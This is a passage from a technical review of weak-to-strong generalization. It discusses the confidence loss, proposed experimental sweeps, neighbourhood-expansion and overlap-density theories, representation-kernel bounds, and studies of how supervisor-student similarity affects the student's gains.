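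Early in training, the extra term would only reinforce the student's mistakes, because the student does not yet know the task. Burns and colleagues therefore raised α from zero over the first fifth of training, so the student began by training on the weak labels alone. They also set the cut-off between yes and no so that half of each batch counted as yes. Otherwise, the student could satisfy the extra term by giving the same answer to every example.

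When the smallest supervisors taught the largest student on language tasks, the confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. For models close in size it made little difference or did slight harm. Later results with open models are less consistent. EleutherAI found only weak evidence of an improvement, and *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* reports PGRs that vary greatly between datasets and supervisors:

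| Supervisor | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 61.0% | −10.8% | 27.5% |
| Qwen-1.8B | 59.4% | 32.9% | 20.9% |

BoolQ consists of yes/no reading questions, and CosmosQA tests commonsense reading comprehension. Plain fine-tuning gave a positive PGR in all six cases, but the confidence loss made it negative with the GPT-2 supervisor on BoolQ.

The confidence loss resembles regularisation because it stops the student from fitting the weak labels closely. However, it helps only if the student's own answers are better than the labels they override. We would therefore also expect its success in 2023 if pretraining had already given the largest student the relevant concept. A penalty that weakens the fit without favouring the student's answers would better distinguish this explanation from regularisation.

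### Four sweeps that could separate the explanations

The proposed design below varies one limit at a time and compares the resulting curve with what two explanations predict. The first explanation is that the limit itself produces the gain. The second is that the student's features cannot express the supervisor's errors, in which case a gain should remain after the limit is removed.

| What changes | If the limit produces the gain | If the student cannot express the errors |
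|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's penalty, from zero to its best value | Gain falls to zero | Some gain remains at the best value |
| Student's penalty, from zero upwards | No gain at zero, a peak, then a decline | Already a gain at zero |
| Training steps | Gain rises, peaks and disappears | Gain rises and levels off |
| Number of weak labels, with full training | Gain rises, peaks and disappears | Gain rises and levels off |

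The zero-penalty prediction applies only with plenty of labels and full training, since a shortage of either could also hold the student back. A curve that rises and then levels off can occur because the student cannot express the supervisor's errors, but averaging can produce the same curve if the errors have no pattern that the student can predict. The tests that change the weak labels can distinguish these cases.

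As when measuring misfit, the experimenter should start with a linear probe and add fine-tuning afterwards. The sweeps could run as follows:

1. Train supervisors with penalties ranging from zero to well above their best value. The supervisor has true labels anyway, so a separate set of them can legitimately determine that value.
2. For each supervisor, train students with a similar range of penalties.
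3. With the student's penalty at zero, record the student after 50, 100, 200 steps and so on, until its loss on the weak labels stops falling.
4. Repeat the training with 250 weak labels, then 500, and keep doubling until there are many more labels than features.

A stronger supervisor penalty changes the supervisor's errors and also pushes its probabilities towards 50%, which may itself affect the student. The experimenter should therefore repeat the comparison with yes/no labels. If the gain disappears at the best penalty with probability labels but not with yes/no labels, the cause is the supervisor's confidence rather than which answers it gets wrong.

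Label count and training length need to be tested together, because a fixed number of passes means more steps when there are more labels. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the batch size is 32 and students with 2,000 labels peak after 400 steps, or 6.4 passes. If students with 16,000 labels also peak after 400 steps, the number of updates determines when the peak occurs. If they peak after 3,200 steps, which is again 6.4 passes, repeated exposure to the same labels is the more likely cause. If fully trained students still do best with an intermediate number of labels, a shortage of labels must itself cause some of the filtering.

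The learning-rate schedule can distort the sweep over training steps. Many schedules lower the learning rate towards the planned end of training, so a checkpoint taken halfway through a long run is not equivalent to a complete run of half the length. A constant learning rate avoids this problem. Running each length separately also avoids it but takes more compute.

Changing the number of weak labels also changes the strong ceiling if the ceiling model is trained on the same number of true labels. PGR could then rise because the ceiling fell. It is safer to use one ceiling model, trained on the largest set, for every comparison.

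### Choosing the stopping point without true labels

Each of these sweeps produces a curve with a best point, and finding that point requires true labels. In the shrinkage example, calculating s = 2/3 requires the true coefficient and the supervisor's variance. Choosing s to fit the supervisor's predictions alone would give s = 1, because an exact copy fits them perfectly. A student whose penalty, label count or stopping time was chosen with true labels has therefore received true supervision, even if it never trained on a true label.

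Held-out weak labels are a legitimate substitute, but they measure agreement with the supervisor. In the early-stopping example, the student's disagreement with its supervisor falls throughout training, so this criterion would not stop training at time 3. It still captured about a third of the available benefit on the 2023 language tasks, perhaps because it detects students that have started to memorise individual labels.

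The experimenter can still plot the whole curve against true labels to find out which mechanism is at work. But for the reported gain, they should fix the stopping rule beforehand, using either held-out weak labels or other tasks that have true labels. To measure the peak itself, they should use one set of true labels to find it and another to test the student there. The result is still an upper estimate of what weak supervision could achieve by itself.

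## Testing whether neighbouring examples correct the labels

A penalty or a short training run constrains the student on every example, whereas neighbouring examples correct particular labels. Lang and colleagues' theory, which is built on this idea, covers two effects that an experimenter should measure separately. The first is correction, where the student gets an example right that the supervisor labels wrongly, and the second is extension, where the student gets an example right that the supervisor left unlabelled.

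### How neighbours outvote a wrong label

Suppose five negative film reviews are so similar that the student has to give them all the same answer, and the supervisor labels four of them correctly. The student disagrees with one label if it answers "negative" and with four if it answers "positive". Training minimises disagreement, so the student answers "negative" and gets all five right.

If the supervisor had labelled only one of the five correctly, the same process would lead the student to get all five wrong, including the one the supervisor got right.

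Unlike averaging, neighbouring examples can correct labels even when the errors follow a simple rule, provided the rule doesn't mislabel most of a neighbourhood. The invented illustration below has 100 groups of five similar examples. The supervisor mislabels 150 of the 500, so its accuracy is always 70%.

| Where the 150 wrong labels fall | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|
| One in each of 50 groups, two in each of the others | 100% |
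| All five in 30 groups | 70% |
| Three in each of 50 groups | 50% |

### The theorem

Lang and colleagues turn this picture into a bound with three definitions:

- **Neighbourhood.** N(x) is the set of examples that count as similar to x. It could contain the fluent paraphrases of a text, or everything within a certain distance in some model's representation. If x is a neighbour of x′, then x′ is a neighbour of x.
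- **Robustness.** A student is η-robust at x if it gives a different answer to at most a share η of x's neighbours. With η = 0, it treats all of them like x.
- **Expansion.** Take two sets of examples, A and B. They satisfy (c, q)-expansion if every subset U of B that makes up more than a share q of B has enough neighbours in A:

P(N(U) | A) > c × P(U | B)

For correction, A contains the wrongly labelled examples of one class and B contains the correctly labelled examples of the same class. If c is large, a student that is right on many correctly labelled examples, and makes the same prediction for neighbouring examples, must also be right on many wrongly labelled ones. The condition only has to hold for subsets that some student of the given kind could get right.

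Let α be the supervisor's error rate in the class, which must be below 50%. For a student that treats neighbours alike on most examples and doesn't disagree with too many labels, the bound is:

student error ≤ disagreement with the weak labels + α(1 − 3c/2) + (2α / (1 − 2α)) × share of examples where the student is not robust

Without expansion, we can only bound the student's error by the disagreement plus α, which never guarantees an improvement. In the five-review example, α is 20%, c is practically 1 and the student disagrees with 20% of the labels, so the bound with expansion is 20% − 10% = 10%. A tighter version of the theorem gives the student's true error, which is zero.

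Disagreement raises this bound, whereas misfit lowers the bound in the misfit theorem. The two results are compatible. A student that treats the five reviews alike must disagree with at least 20% of the labels. It disagrees with exactly 20% only when it answers correctly, so any further disagreement is a mistake.

The second theorem concerns unlabelled examples. It requires them to have neighbours among both the correctly and the wrongly labelled examples, in roughly the usual proportions. For a fully robust student and a negligible q:

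error on unlabelled examples ≤ (disagreement on labelled examples − cα) / (c(1 − 2α))

With c = 1, α = 20% and a disagreement of 26%, the bound is 10%. To see why, suppose the student is wrong on 10% of the correctly labelled examples and 10% of the incorrectly labelled ones. It then disagrees with 10% of the right labels and 90% of the wrong ones, which comes to 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26% of all labels. The formula reverses this calculation to get the error from the disagreement, and robustness extends the result to the unlabelled neighbours.

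### Measuring expansion in film reviews

Lang and colleagues tested the theory on IMDb film reviews, which are either positive or negative. Their supervisor was a crude rule that labelled a review positive if "incredible" occurred more often than "horrible", negative if it occurred less often, and otherwise gave no label. The rule therefore labelled only 6% of the reviews.

They trained two linear students on these labels, one using only word counts and the other using the frozen features of SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that represents whole passages of text. The table gives each student's accuracy in per cent.

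| Test reviews | Share of test set | Rule | Word-count student | SentenceBERT student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative, labelled | 4% | 89.5 | 89.5 | 95.5 |
| Positive, labelled | 2% | 67.1 | 67.1 | 69.1 |
| Negative, unlabelled | 46% | – | 100.0 | 85.8 |
| Positive, unlabelled | 48% | – | 0.0 | 74.9 |

The word-count student copied the rule exactly and called all the reviews the rule didn't cover negative. The same kind of student reached 84.9% when trained on true labels, so it could have learned more, but the two words in the rule were enough to fit the weak labels. The SentenceBERT student scored 81.8% overall, compared with 89.4% when trained on true labels. Nearly all of its accuracy is extension, because the rule labelled so few reviews. Correction was clear only for negative reviews. For positive ones, the average gain of two points was smaller than the variation between training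 runs.

Measuring expansion directly is harder because a sample of real reviews contains almost no pairs that are paraphrases of each other. The researchers therefore had to generate the neighbours. A paraphrasing model rewrote labelled reviews so that they contained neither of the two words, which gave unlabelled neighbours. GPT-4 then reworded a sentence in each of these to include the word that would produce the correct label. The researchers used a classifier trained on true labels to discard paraphrases whose sentiment seemed to have changed.

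Finding the subset with the worst expansion is computationally intractable. Lang and colleagues instead trained the student five times on different samples, calculated c for the reviews that each version got right, and kept the lowest value. The bound and the student's error in its worst run were:

| Labelled reviews | Rule's error | Disagreement | Measured c | Bound | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
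| Negative | 11% | 12% | 0.85 | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 33% | 29% | 0.50 | 37% | 35% |

The bound correctly distinguished the class with label correction from the class without it. For unlabelled negative reviews, the bound was 37% and the student's worst error was 16%, compared with 33% and 29% for unlabelled positive reviews.

These figures are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers left the robustness term out of the calculation. Each 10% of examples on which the student is not robust would add about 19 points to the bound for positive reviews and about 3 for negative ones. Five training runs may also miss the worst subset, which would make c look too large. Finally, comparing two classes in one dataset provides only one test of whether the calculation can distinguish success from failure.

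Burns and colleagues had tried to strengthen the mechanism in ordinary language tasks by having the strong student rephrase its inputs and penalising it for answering the two versions differently. This brought no improvement on the datasets they tested, although they had not tuned the method carefully. Perhaps the students were already consistent, or perhaps a language-model supervisor also treats paraphrases alike. In the second case, a supervisor that mislabels a text would mislabel its paraphrases too, leaving no correctly labelled neighbours to help. Rephrasing easily changes the output of a two-word rule, so paraphrases may correct fewer labels under an ordinary weak supervisor than they did with the film reviews.

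### Examples with an easy and a hard pattern

If paraphrases don't supply the correctly labelled neighbours, something else must connect the examples a supervisor gets right to those it gets wrong. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024) proposed that examples containing two patterns provide this connection.

Consider a supervisor that recognises only words such as "horrible", and a student that can also understand a description of people walking out of the cinema. There are then three useful kinds of review:

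- An easy-only review contains the word but no such description. The supervisor usually labels it correctly.
- A hard-only review contains the description but not the word. The supervisor has to guess.
- An overlapping review contains both. The supervisor labels it correctly because of the word, and the student can learn from the label what the description means.

The student can then apply what it has learned to hard-only reviews. The overlap density is the share of overlapping examples in the data. Shin and colleagues adapted the correction theorem to this case by treating the correctly labelled overlapping examples as neighbours of the wrongly labelled hard-only ones. Oh and colleagues later used a similar division in their theory of image-style networks. Their linear supervisor is right on only half of the hard-only data, although a suitable student network could classify all of it correctly.

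In a simulation, Shin and colleagues gave each example 20 easy and 20 hard features and hid the hard ones from the supervisor. As they trained students on more overlapping examples, accuracy rose mostly on hard-only test items. Adding easy-only examples instead did not improve accuracy on those items. The comparison is well controlled because the easy features follow the same distribution in overlapping and easy-only examples, so the labels are equally accurate on average. Adding hard-only examples did not help either, because their labels were too unreliable.

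In real data, nobody knows which examples overlap. The detection method has two steps:

1. Sort the examples by the supervisor's confidence and look for a point where the scores change abruptly. Treat everything below it as hard-only.
2. Compare each remaining example with all the hard-only ones, using a network's last-layer activations. Sort the examples by their highest similarity to any hard-only example and look for another abrupt change. Those above it count as overlapping and those below it as easy-only.

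Shin and colleagues applied this to 19 language datasets, with the same pair of models that EleutherAI had used and a linear probe as the student. For each dataset, they kept the number of training examples fixed and varied the overlapping share from 0 to 100%. Student accuracy generally rose as the overlapping share increased. It approached the strong ceiling in some datasets, but stayed close to the supervisor's accuracy or fell below it in others. The patterns were similar in nine further datasets, where a combination of simple labelling rules acted as the supervisor.

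This experiment kept the training set the same size but did not control for the accuracy of its labels. In the data on preferences between assistant answers, for example, the method found about 1,976 overlapping, 296 easy-only and 2,729 hard-only examples. A random sample without overlap would be about 90% hard-only examples, the ones on which the supervisor was least confident. Replacing these with overlapping examples would probably improve the student by making the labels more accurate, even if the student learned nothing from the hard patterns.

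The same problem affects the data-selection experiments. Shin and colleagues divided each dataset into two sources with 90% and 10% overlap, and had an algorithm decide where to draw the next batch. The algorithm scored each source by its measured overlap plus a bonus that shrank each time it used the source:

score = measured overlap + √(2 ln(number of rounds) / times used)

With 25 rounds and accurate detection, this rule would choose the richer source about 21 times, giving an average overlap of 77%, compared with 50% for choosing at random. Students trained on the selected data did better on some datasets, including one of product reviews and one of dialogues. Shin and colleagues warn that selecting data this way will not help where overlap is rare or detection is poor. In their simulations, mistaking hard-only examples for overlapping ones did considerable damage, while mistaking easy-only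 examples for overlapping ones had little effect until the error rate reached about 30%.

### Training on easy examples with correct labels

To isolate extension from correction, researchers can train the student only on easy examples, all correctly labelled. With no wrong labels to correct, any improvement on harder examples must come from extending what the student has learned.

Burns and colleagues did this with chess puzzles, which are rated for difficulty by how well people do on them. They trained models on puzzles rated no higher than a cut-off, which they varied from 800 to 1,300, and tested them on puzzles of every difficulty. Even training on the easiest puzzles improved average accuracy over the untrained model. Accuracy often improved even on puzzles rated 1,500 or more, well above the training range. But on puzzles rated 2,000 or above, the trained models did no better than the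 untrained one, and sometimes slightly worse.

Extension therefore worked over a moderate distance but not over a larger one. A theory based on neighbours would predict this, and so would overlap density if very easy puzzles contain none of the patterns that hard ones require. But the ratings measure how hard a whole puzzle is for people, while the models had to give only the first move. The distance between easy and hard puzzles may therefore be different for a model.

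For language tasks, Burns and colleagues defined an example's difficulty by the smallest model that got it right, provided all larger ones did too. They trained models on correctly labelled examples up to various levels of difficulty, keeping the number of examples the same. Accuracy on the full test set generally rose as they included harder examples, although large models trained only on easy examples often did well. For small models, accuracy fell again once the examples became too difficult for them to fit.

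Difficulty may matter less under other training methods. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) studied on-policy distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher's assessment of the student's own writing. Students improved greatly whether they trained on grade-school or very advanced mathematics problems, and the final average scores differed by less than two points. The experiment did not use weak labels, but it suggests that harder examples are not necessarily more useful.

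### Changing the overlap while keeping the labels equally accurate

A decisive test would change the overlap and hold both the size of the training set and the accuracy of its labels fixed. The following design is a proposal:

1. Run the detection method and set the hard-only examples aside. Comparing overlapping examples with easy-only ones removes most of the difference in label quality.
2. Draw equally many overlapping and easy-only examples. Use true labels to give both samples the same number of errors in each class, and match them for the supervisor's confidence and for length.
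3. Train one student on each sample with weak labels, and one on each with true labels.
4. Test all four on hard-only questions that played no part in the detection.

In PAWS, a dataset of sentence pairs, some of which are paraphrases, Shin and colleagues' method found about 663 overlapping and 1,808 easy-only examples. An experimenter could draw 600 of each, with 480 right labels and 120 wrong ones in each sample. Other datasets are less suitable. For example, the method found only about 126 easy-only examples in CoLA, which tests grammatical judgement.

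Comparing these results with those of students trained on true labels shows how much of the benefit is extension. Suppose, with invented numbers, that overlapping examples raise accuracy on hard-only questions by eight points under weak labels. If they also add eight points under true labels, they are better training examples even when the labels are correct. If they add only two, most of their benefit under weak labels comes from reducing the effect of wrong labels on the student.

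Selecting examples can change more than their overlap. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* found that stricter filtering by the supervisor's uncertainty made the labels more accurate but removed hard questions and changed the mix of topics. Beyond a certain threshold, the student got worse. Burns and colleagues kept only the 5 to 20% of examples on which the supervisor was most confident, which helped when the labels were about 60% accurate but not when they were 70 to 80% accurate.

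Another proposed test avoids the selection problem by editing the texts that Lang and colleagues' two-word rule labels. In each labelled review, the experimenter keeps every sentence that contains "incredible" or "horrible" and replaces the rest with sentences from randomly chosen reviews that contain neither word. The rule still gives each review the same label, and the experimenter keeps the original true answer, so the number of examples and the accuracy of the labels do not change. But the rest of the text no longer indicates the answer. The experimenter then trains students with 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of the reviews edited, and tests them on intact reviews that the rule cannot label.

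If the student needs overlap, its accuracy should fall towards 50% as the edited share approaches 100%. If accuracy stays high, the student's features must already have linked the two words to sentiment in general, which would support the explanation that pretraining supplied the concept. The remaining sentences may contain other clues, so a stricter test would keep only the two words.

### Who decides what counts as similar

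The theorem holds for any definition of a neighbourhood, which makes it easy to argue in a circle. An experimenter might call two examples neighbours if the trained student has similar activations on them. The student tends to have similar activations on examples to which it gives the same answer, so if it corrected many labels, the corrected examples will be close to correctly labelled ones, whatever caused the correction.

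Making neighbourhoods larger does not solve the problem, because it makes expansion easier to satisfy but robustness harder. If all reviews with the same true sentiment count as neighbours, expansion is perfect, but a fully robust student has to give every review in a class the same answer. Assuming robustness then means assuming most of what the theorem should explain. An experimenter should therefore fix the neighbourhoods in advance and report both expansion and robustness.

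Lang and colleagues partly avoided this circularity by using paraphrases from other models. But they discarded paraphrases whose sentiment had changed according to a classifier trained on true labels, and this may have removed some cases where a student would be inconsistent.

Shin and colleagues tested whether overlap depends on the model used to find it. They detected overlapping examples with a small neural network and used them to train XGBoost, a method based on decision trees. Accuracy again tended to rise with overlap, which suggests that the detected examples share a property that isn't specific to one network. That property could still be the quality of their labels, because the first detection step relies on the supervisor's confidence regardless of which student is trained later.

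It is safer to measure similarity using features frozen before any training on weak labels, but if they come from the student's own pretraining, the neighbour explanation becomes hard to separate from the pretraining explanation. A third model's features or human judgements of similarity would be more independent. For each example the supervisor mislabels, the experimenter could then calculate what share of its neighbours has the right label, and use this to predict before training which errors the student will correct. The experimenter should compare this prediction with one based only on the ceiling model's confidence, since easy questions may both have well-labelled neighbours and be easy to correct without them.

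## Comparing the two models' internal representations

Whether two examples are similar depends on the features of the model used to compare them. An experimenter can therefore compare the supervisor's and student's activations directly, without using neighbourhoods. Two theories use such comparisons to predict which of the supervisor's errors the student inherits. One covers errors the supervisor makes because it lacks suitable features, and the other covers errors it makes because it had too little training data.

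### What the student can learn and the supervisor cannot

Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, compared the two models through their principal components, which are the combinations of activations that vary most from one example to another. Their theory covers linear probes on both models. The comparison has three steps:

1. Run both models on the same n examples and keep the leading principal components of each model's activations.
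2. For every pair of examples, multiply the matching components and add up the results. This gives each model an n × n table called a kernel, in which a high value means that the model represents the two examples similarly. Both kernels cover the same examples, so we can compare them even if one model has many more activations.
3. Convert each kernel K into a matrix P that describes what the probe would learn:

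P = (K/n) × (K/n + βI)⁻¹

Here I is the identity matrix, and β is the total strength of regularisation, explicit or implicit. Multiplying a list of labels by P gives the model's predictions after training on those labels. Patterns that the model represents strongly shrink only slightly, and the others shrink more. With β = 0.1, a pattern with a strength of 1 in K/n keeps 91% of its size, and one with a strength of 0.01 keeps 9%.

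Write y for the true labels, and P_w and P_s for the matrices of the weak supervisor and the strong student. The supervisor's labels are roughly P_w y, so the student trained on them predicts P_s P_w y. The ceiling model predicts P_s y. Subtracting one from the other gives the main result:

average squared difference between student and ceiling ≈ ‖P_s(I − P_w)y‖² / n

The term (I − P_w)y is the supervisor's error, and multiplying it by P_s keeps only the part that the student's components can express. The student inherits only that part, as in Li and Cai's analysis. When the ceiling model is nearly perfect, the formula gives the student's error itself.

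The theorem requires the remaining components to be harmless, either because they are very small or because they are so numerous and irregular that any two examples look unrelated in them.

### Why overfitting can be harmless

In Lang and colleagues' theory, the student corrects a wrong label by not fitting it. Xue and colleagues showed that a student can fit every wrong label in its training data and still correct the weak model's errors on new examples.

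In the paper's illustration, the true answer y follows a bell curve with a variance of 1. The supervisor has one useful feature, and 60% of its variance comes from y and 40% from unrelated noise. The best prediction from this feature is 0.6y plus 0.49 times the noise. The supervisor's squared error is therefore 0.40, with 0.16 from the missing 0.4y and 0.24 from the noise. The student has a feature that equals y exactly and a very large number of meaningless ones.

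The student uses its good feature to learn the 0.6y in the labels. That feature cannot fit the noise, so the student memorises the noise with its meaningless features. As in Wu and Sahai's theory, noise spread over so many features hardly affects predictions on new examples. With 1,000 weak labels and a million meaningless features (invented numbers), the noise would add only about 0.24 × 1,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.00024 to the squared error. The student's squared error on new examples is therefore about 0.16, although its training loss is close to zero.

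The student's remaining error is 0.16, the square of the supervisor's 0.40, which matches the limit that Medvedev and colleagues found for random-feature students. On fresh examples, the student and supervisor disagree by 0.24, which equals the student's gain over the supervisor, as the projection theorem predicts.

### Predicting the student's error without labels

The formula contains the true labels, which would be unavailable if the supervision were really weak. Xue and colleagues therefore replaced it with an upper limit, based on the most that P_s(I − P_w) can stretch any list of labels. Calculating this number requires only the two models' activations on unlabelled examples. They tested whether it predicts the student's error in three settings, each with one student and many supervisors:

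| Tasks | Student | Supervisors | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three physical properties of molecules | MolBERT | 150 small transformers | Linear output only |
| Two sets of moral judgements | NV-Embed-v2 | 22 text-embedding models | Linear output only |
| Science questions, product reviews, reading comprehension | Qwen-7B | 28 smaller language models | Whole model |

The last two rows together cover five language tasks and 52 language models. In all three settings, supervisors that scored lower on the measure tended to produce students with lower error. The measure also reflected differences that model size did not. Some of the smallest molecular supervisors produced better students than larger ones did, probably because the smaller ones had more pretraining. Among the smaller language models, the number of activations predicted the student's error poorly, but the measure still predicted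 it.

The measure has four settings, which determine how many components to keep and how much regularisation to assume for each model. Xue and colleagues used labelled results to choose them, so the complete procedure needs labels. For the moral judgements, they chose the settings on half of the supervisors and tested them on the other half, repeating this for 20 random splits. The rank correlation averaged 0.885 on one dataset and 0.67 on the other, with standard deviations of 0.16 and 0.20.

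The correlation reported for fine-tuning whole models is inflated because it is the best result from 98 combinations of settings tried on each dataset. But even the worst combination gave a correlation of about 0.6 on all three datasets. With 28 independent supervisors, two unrelated quantities would have a correlation above 0.4 or below -0.4 less than 5% of the time. The supervisors were not fully independent, because seven belonged to one family, but chance is still an unlikely explanation.

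The measure can correlate strongly with the student's error without predicting the gain. If the supervisor's features improve, P_w covers more of the truth and the measure falls, but the supervisor also becomes more accurate, which usually makes the student more accurate whether or not it corrects any of the supervisor's errors. An experimenter should therefore check whether the measure still predicts the student's error among supervisors of equal accuracy, or whether it predicts the correction rate.

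Another problem with the upper limit is that it depends on the pattern for which the supervisor falls furthest behind the student, whether or not that pattern is relevant to the task. For example, a student that knows much more chemistry than its supervisor could get a poor value on a task about film reviews.

### When different features filter out noise

Xue and colleagues assume enough data for the principal components to be reliable, so the supervisor's errors come from its features. *Discrepancies are Virtue* covers the opposite case, in which both models' features are good enough for the task and the supervisor errs because it learned from a limited number of noisy true labels.

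The theory uses three numbers. The intrinsic dimensions d_w and d_s count the independent directions in which the supervisor's and the student's features vary. The overlap o measures how many of those directions the two models share. It is the sum of the squared cosines of the angles between the two sets of directions, so it can be a fraction. With n true labels, N weak labels and a noise variance of σ², the variances are:

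supervisor variance = σ² × d_w / (n − d_w − 1)

student variance = σ² × [o + (d_s/N) × (d_w − o)] / (n − d_w − 1)

Noise in the true labels causes a small error in the supervisor along each of its d_w directions. The student reproduces this error in the directions it shares with the supervisor, and more weak labels do not reduce it. In the other directions, the error depends on features the student lacks, so it acts like random label noise in the student's training and averages out as N grows.

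The paper's example is recognising the make of a car. If the supervisor relies on the shape of the body and the student on the badge, the supervisor's mistakes about body shapes will be nearly unrelated to the features the student uses.

The theory's simulations used 200 supervisor directions and 100 student directions. The formulas give the following shares of the supervisor's variance that remain in the student:

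| Overlap | 1,000 weak labels | 10,000 weak labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.5% | 6.0% |
| 50 | 32.5% | 25.8% |
| 90 | 50.5% | 45.6% |

Even if the overlap were 100, the largest possible here, the student would keep only 55% of the variance with 1,000 weak labels, because it has half as many directions as its supervisor. Low overlap and low student dimension therefore contribute separately to the gain.

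In the simulations, a student with an overlap of 10 could outperform both its supervisor and a strong model trained directly on the supervisor's true labels. With an overlap of 90, it still outperformed the supervisor but not the directly trained model. When the noise was too low to dominate the error, the student could do worse than its supervisor.

The paper also reports that PGR was closely related to these dimensions when five image classifiers from the ResNet family taught a larger vision model, CLIP, to estimate people's ages from photographs. This is weaker support for the role of overlap than the simulations, because differences in the experiment's estimate of overlap mostly reflect differences in dimension. The two models' activations have different coordinates, with no known correspondence between their directions, so the paper matched them with a random rotation. On average, this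 gives an overlap of d_s × d_w divided by the larger of the two models' numbers of activations, whatever the features represent. A student with 100 directions and a supervisor with 200, among 1,000 activations, would get an overlap of about 20 even if each of the student's directions had an exact counterpart in the supervisor. Comparing the models' activations on the same examples, as the kernels do, avoids this problem.

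Both theories predict that a student inherits more of its supervisor's errors if it gains access to the features behind them. They can favour different supervisors for the same student, however. In Xue and colleagues' formula, a supervisor that shares more of the student's useful features has an advantage because it misses less of what the student could have learned. In the variance formula, more overlap at the same dimension only passes on more noise. Which effect is larger depends on how many true labels the supervisor had, because additional labels reduce the noise but cannot supply missing features.

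### Similar mistakes and smaller gains

Internal features are difficult to compare between model families, but outputs are not. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how often two models give the same answers beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

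Suppose a supervisor is 70% accurate and a student 75% accurate on yes/no questions. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 0.70 × 0.75 + 0.30 × 0.25 = 60% of the questions. If they actually agree on 80%, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.5. The full version of this measure uses the models' probabilities instead of single answers.

Goel and colleagues paired four supervisors of one to three billion parameters with three students of seven to nine billion, on 15 of the language tasks from the 2023 study. They measured how similar the two models in each pair were, then trained the student with the confidence loss. Students improved more when they were less similar to their supervisors, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and improvement.

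Improvement here means the student's gain over its own starting accuracy, not over its supervisor's accuracy. The students started at an average of 75.1%, below the supervisors' 79.2%, and ended at 82.5%. A student that starts far behind has more room to improve, and its answers also differ more from the supervisor's. After Goel and colleagues controlled for the initial difference in accuracy, the correlation between similarity and improvement shrank to −0.35. It was still statistically significant, but similarity accounted for only about 12% of the remaining variation, compared with 72% of the variation before the control.

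They also divided the test questions according to whether the supervisor and the ceiling model answered correctly. Where the supervisor was wrong and the ceiling model right, the trained student was right 71.9% of the time, which they attribute to elicitation. Where the supervisor was right and the ceiling model wrong, the student was right 42.2% of the time, which they attribute to knowledge the supervisor has and the student lacks.

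In the published averages, the supervisors scored 79.2% and the ceiling models 86.3%, and at least one of the two was right on 89.2% of the questions. Only the ceiling model was therefore right on about 10% of the questions, and only the supervisor on about 3%. The student's correct answers in these two groups contribute roughly 7.2 and 1.2 points to its accuracy, so knowledge passed on by the supervisor accounts for at most a small part of the student's score.

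Even the 1.2 points may be too high. When two strong models are trained on the same true labels with different random seeds, one will sometimes be right where the other is wrong. An experimenter could train a second ceiling model and count how often it succeeds where the first one fails. Only the student's success beyond that rate requires help from the supervisor. The 71.9% does not prove elicitation either, because averaging or correction by neighbouring examples could produce the same answers.

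Goel and colleagues compared 130 language models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when different developers had built them. If similarity does reduce the gain, the gain may shrink as models become more capable. Goel and colleagues warn that their evidence is only correlational. Establishing a cause would require making a model less similar to its supervisor without making it less capable, which they call an open problem.

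### Features that change during fine-tuning

All these comparisons use features measured before the student's training, but full fine-tuning also changes the features. Burns and colleagues tested whether the change makes the right answer easier to find. They extended their comparison of probes and fine-tuning with a probe on a model that they had first fine-tuned on weak labels:

| Training | Accuracy |
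|---|---|
| Probe with true labels on the original activations | 72% |
| Fine-tuning on weak labels, then a probe with true labels | 78% |
| Full fine-tuning on true labels | 82% |

A linear probe on the original model's activations scored ten points below full fine-tuning. When the model was first fine-tuned on imperfect labels, a new probe scored six points higher. Both probes were trained on true labels, so the six points must come from changes in the activations. Burns and colleagues concluded that weak supervision had made the right concept more salient, meaning easier for a linear classifier to pick out.

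This suggests elicitation, because a model seems unlikely to build a better representation of the truth from flawed labels unless it already had most of what it needed. But weak labels contain a lot of correct information. If a supervisor is right 70% of the time and its errors average out, it could teach the student a new feature, which would raise the probe's accuracy just as making an existing feature more prominent would.

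The comparison doesn't rule out other explanations. Fine-tuning may have taught the model to handle the yes/no format, which would help on any task in that format. It may also have suppressed irrelevant activations, so that the probe needed fewer examples to find the answer. An experimenter could test the effect of format by first fine-tuning the student on a different task with the same layout. If the probe then scores 76%, for example, most of the six points depend little on the weak labels.

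### What the student has to know beforehand

Mathematical models of feature learning show that elicitation is possible but not always necessary. They differ mainly in what the student has before it sees any weak labels:

| Theory | What the student has at the start | What it learns from the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Oh and colleagues | Random weights and a more flexible architecture | Easy and hard signals |
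| Moniri and Hassani | The hard feature | The easy feature |
| Awano and Suzuki | A small set of directions that includes the right one | Which direction is right |

Oh and colleagues gave the student no prior knowledge. Each example in their theory has three patches, two with signals about the answer and one with noise. A hard signal can appear with a plus or a minus sign and means the same either way. A linear supervisor has to give opposite scores to a signal and its negative, so it can only guess on examples that have only hard signals. The student's ReLU units ignore negative inputs, so the student can use one unit for each sign and recognise both.

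As in Shin and colleagues' account, the student learns the hard signals from examples that also contain an easy one. When data are scarce, the student fits all the weak labels, including the wrong ones. It still does well on new examples only if the number of training examples exceeds a threshold. When data are plentiful, its test error can fall close to zero early in training, before it fits the wrong labels. The student learns all these signals during training, so a gain over the supervisor is not by itself evidence of elicitation.

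Moniri and Hassani assume that the student already has the skills that are hard to learn. They compare the task to holding a conversation in an unfamiliar language, which requires both general reasoning and knowledge of that language. Reasoning is hard to learn but useful for many tasks, so a pretrained student already has it. Vocabulary and grammar are easier to learn but specific to the language, so the student has to learn them from its supervisor.

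In the mathematical version, the true answer is the sum of an easy function of one direction and a hard function of another. One step of gradient training moves the weights towards the average of answer times input. The easy function tends to rise with its input, so this average has a clear component along the easy direction. A hard function such as z² − 1 has the same value at z and −z, so its contributions cancel. After one step from random weights, the supervisor has learned the easy direction but not the hard one. A student that starts with the hard direction learns the easy one from the supervisor's labels and keeps both.

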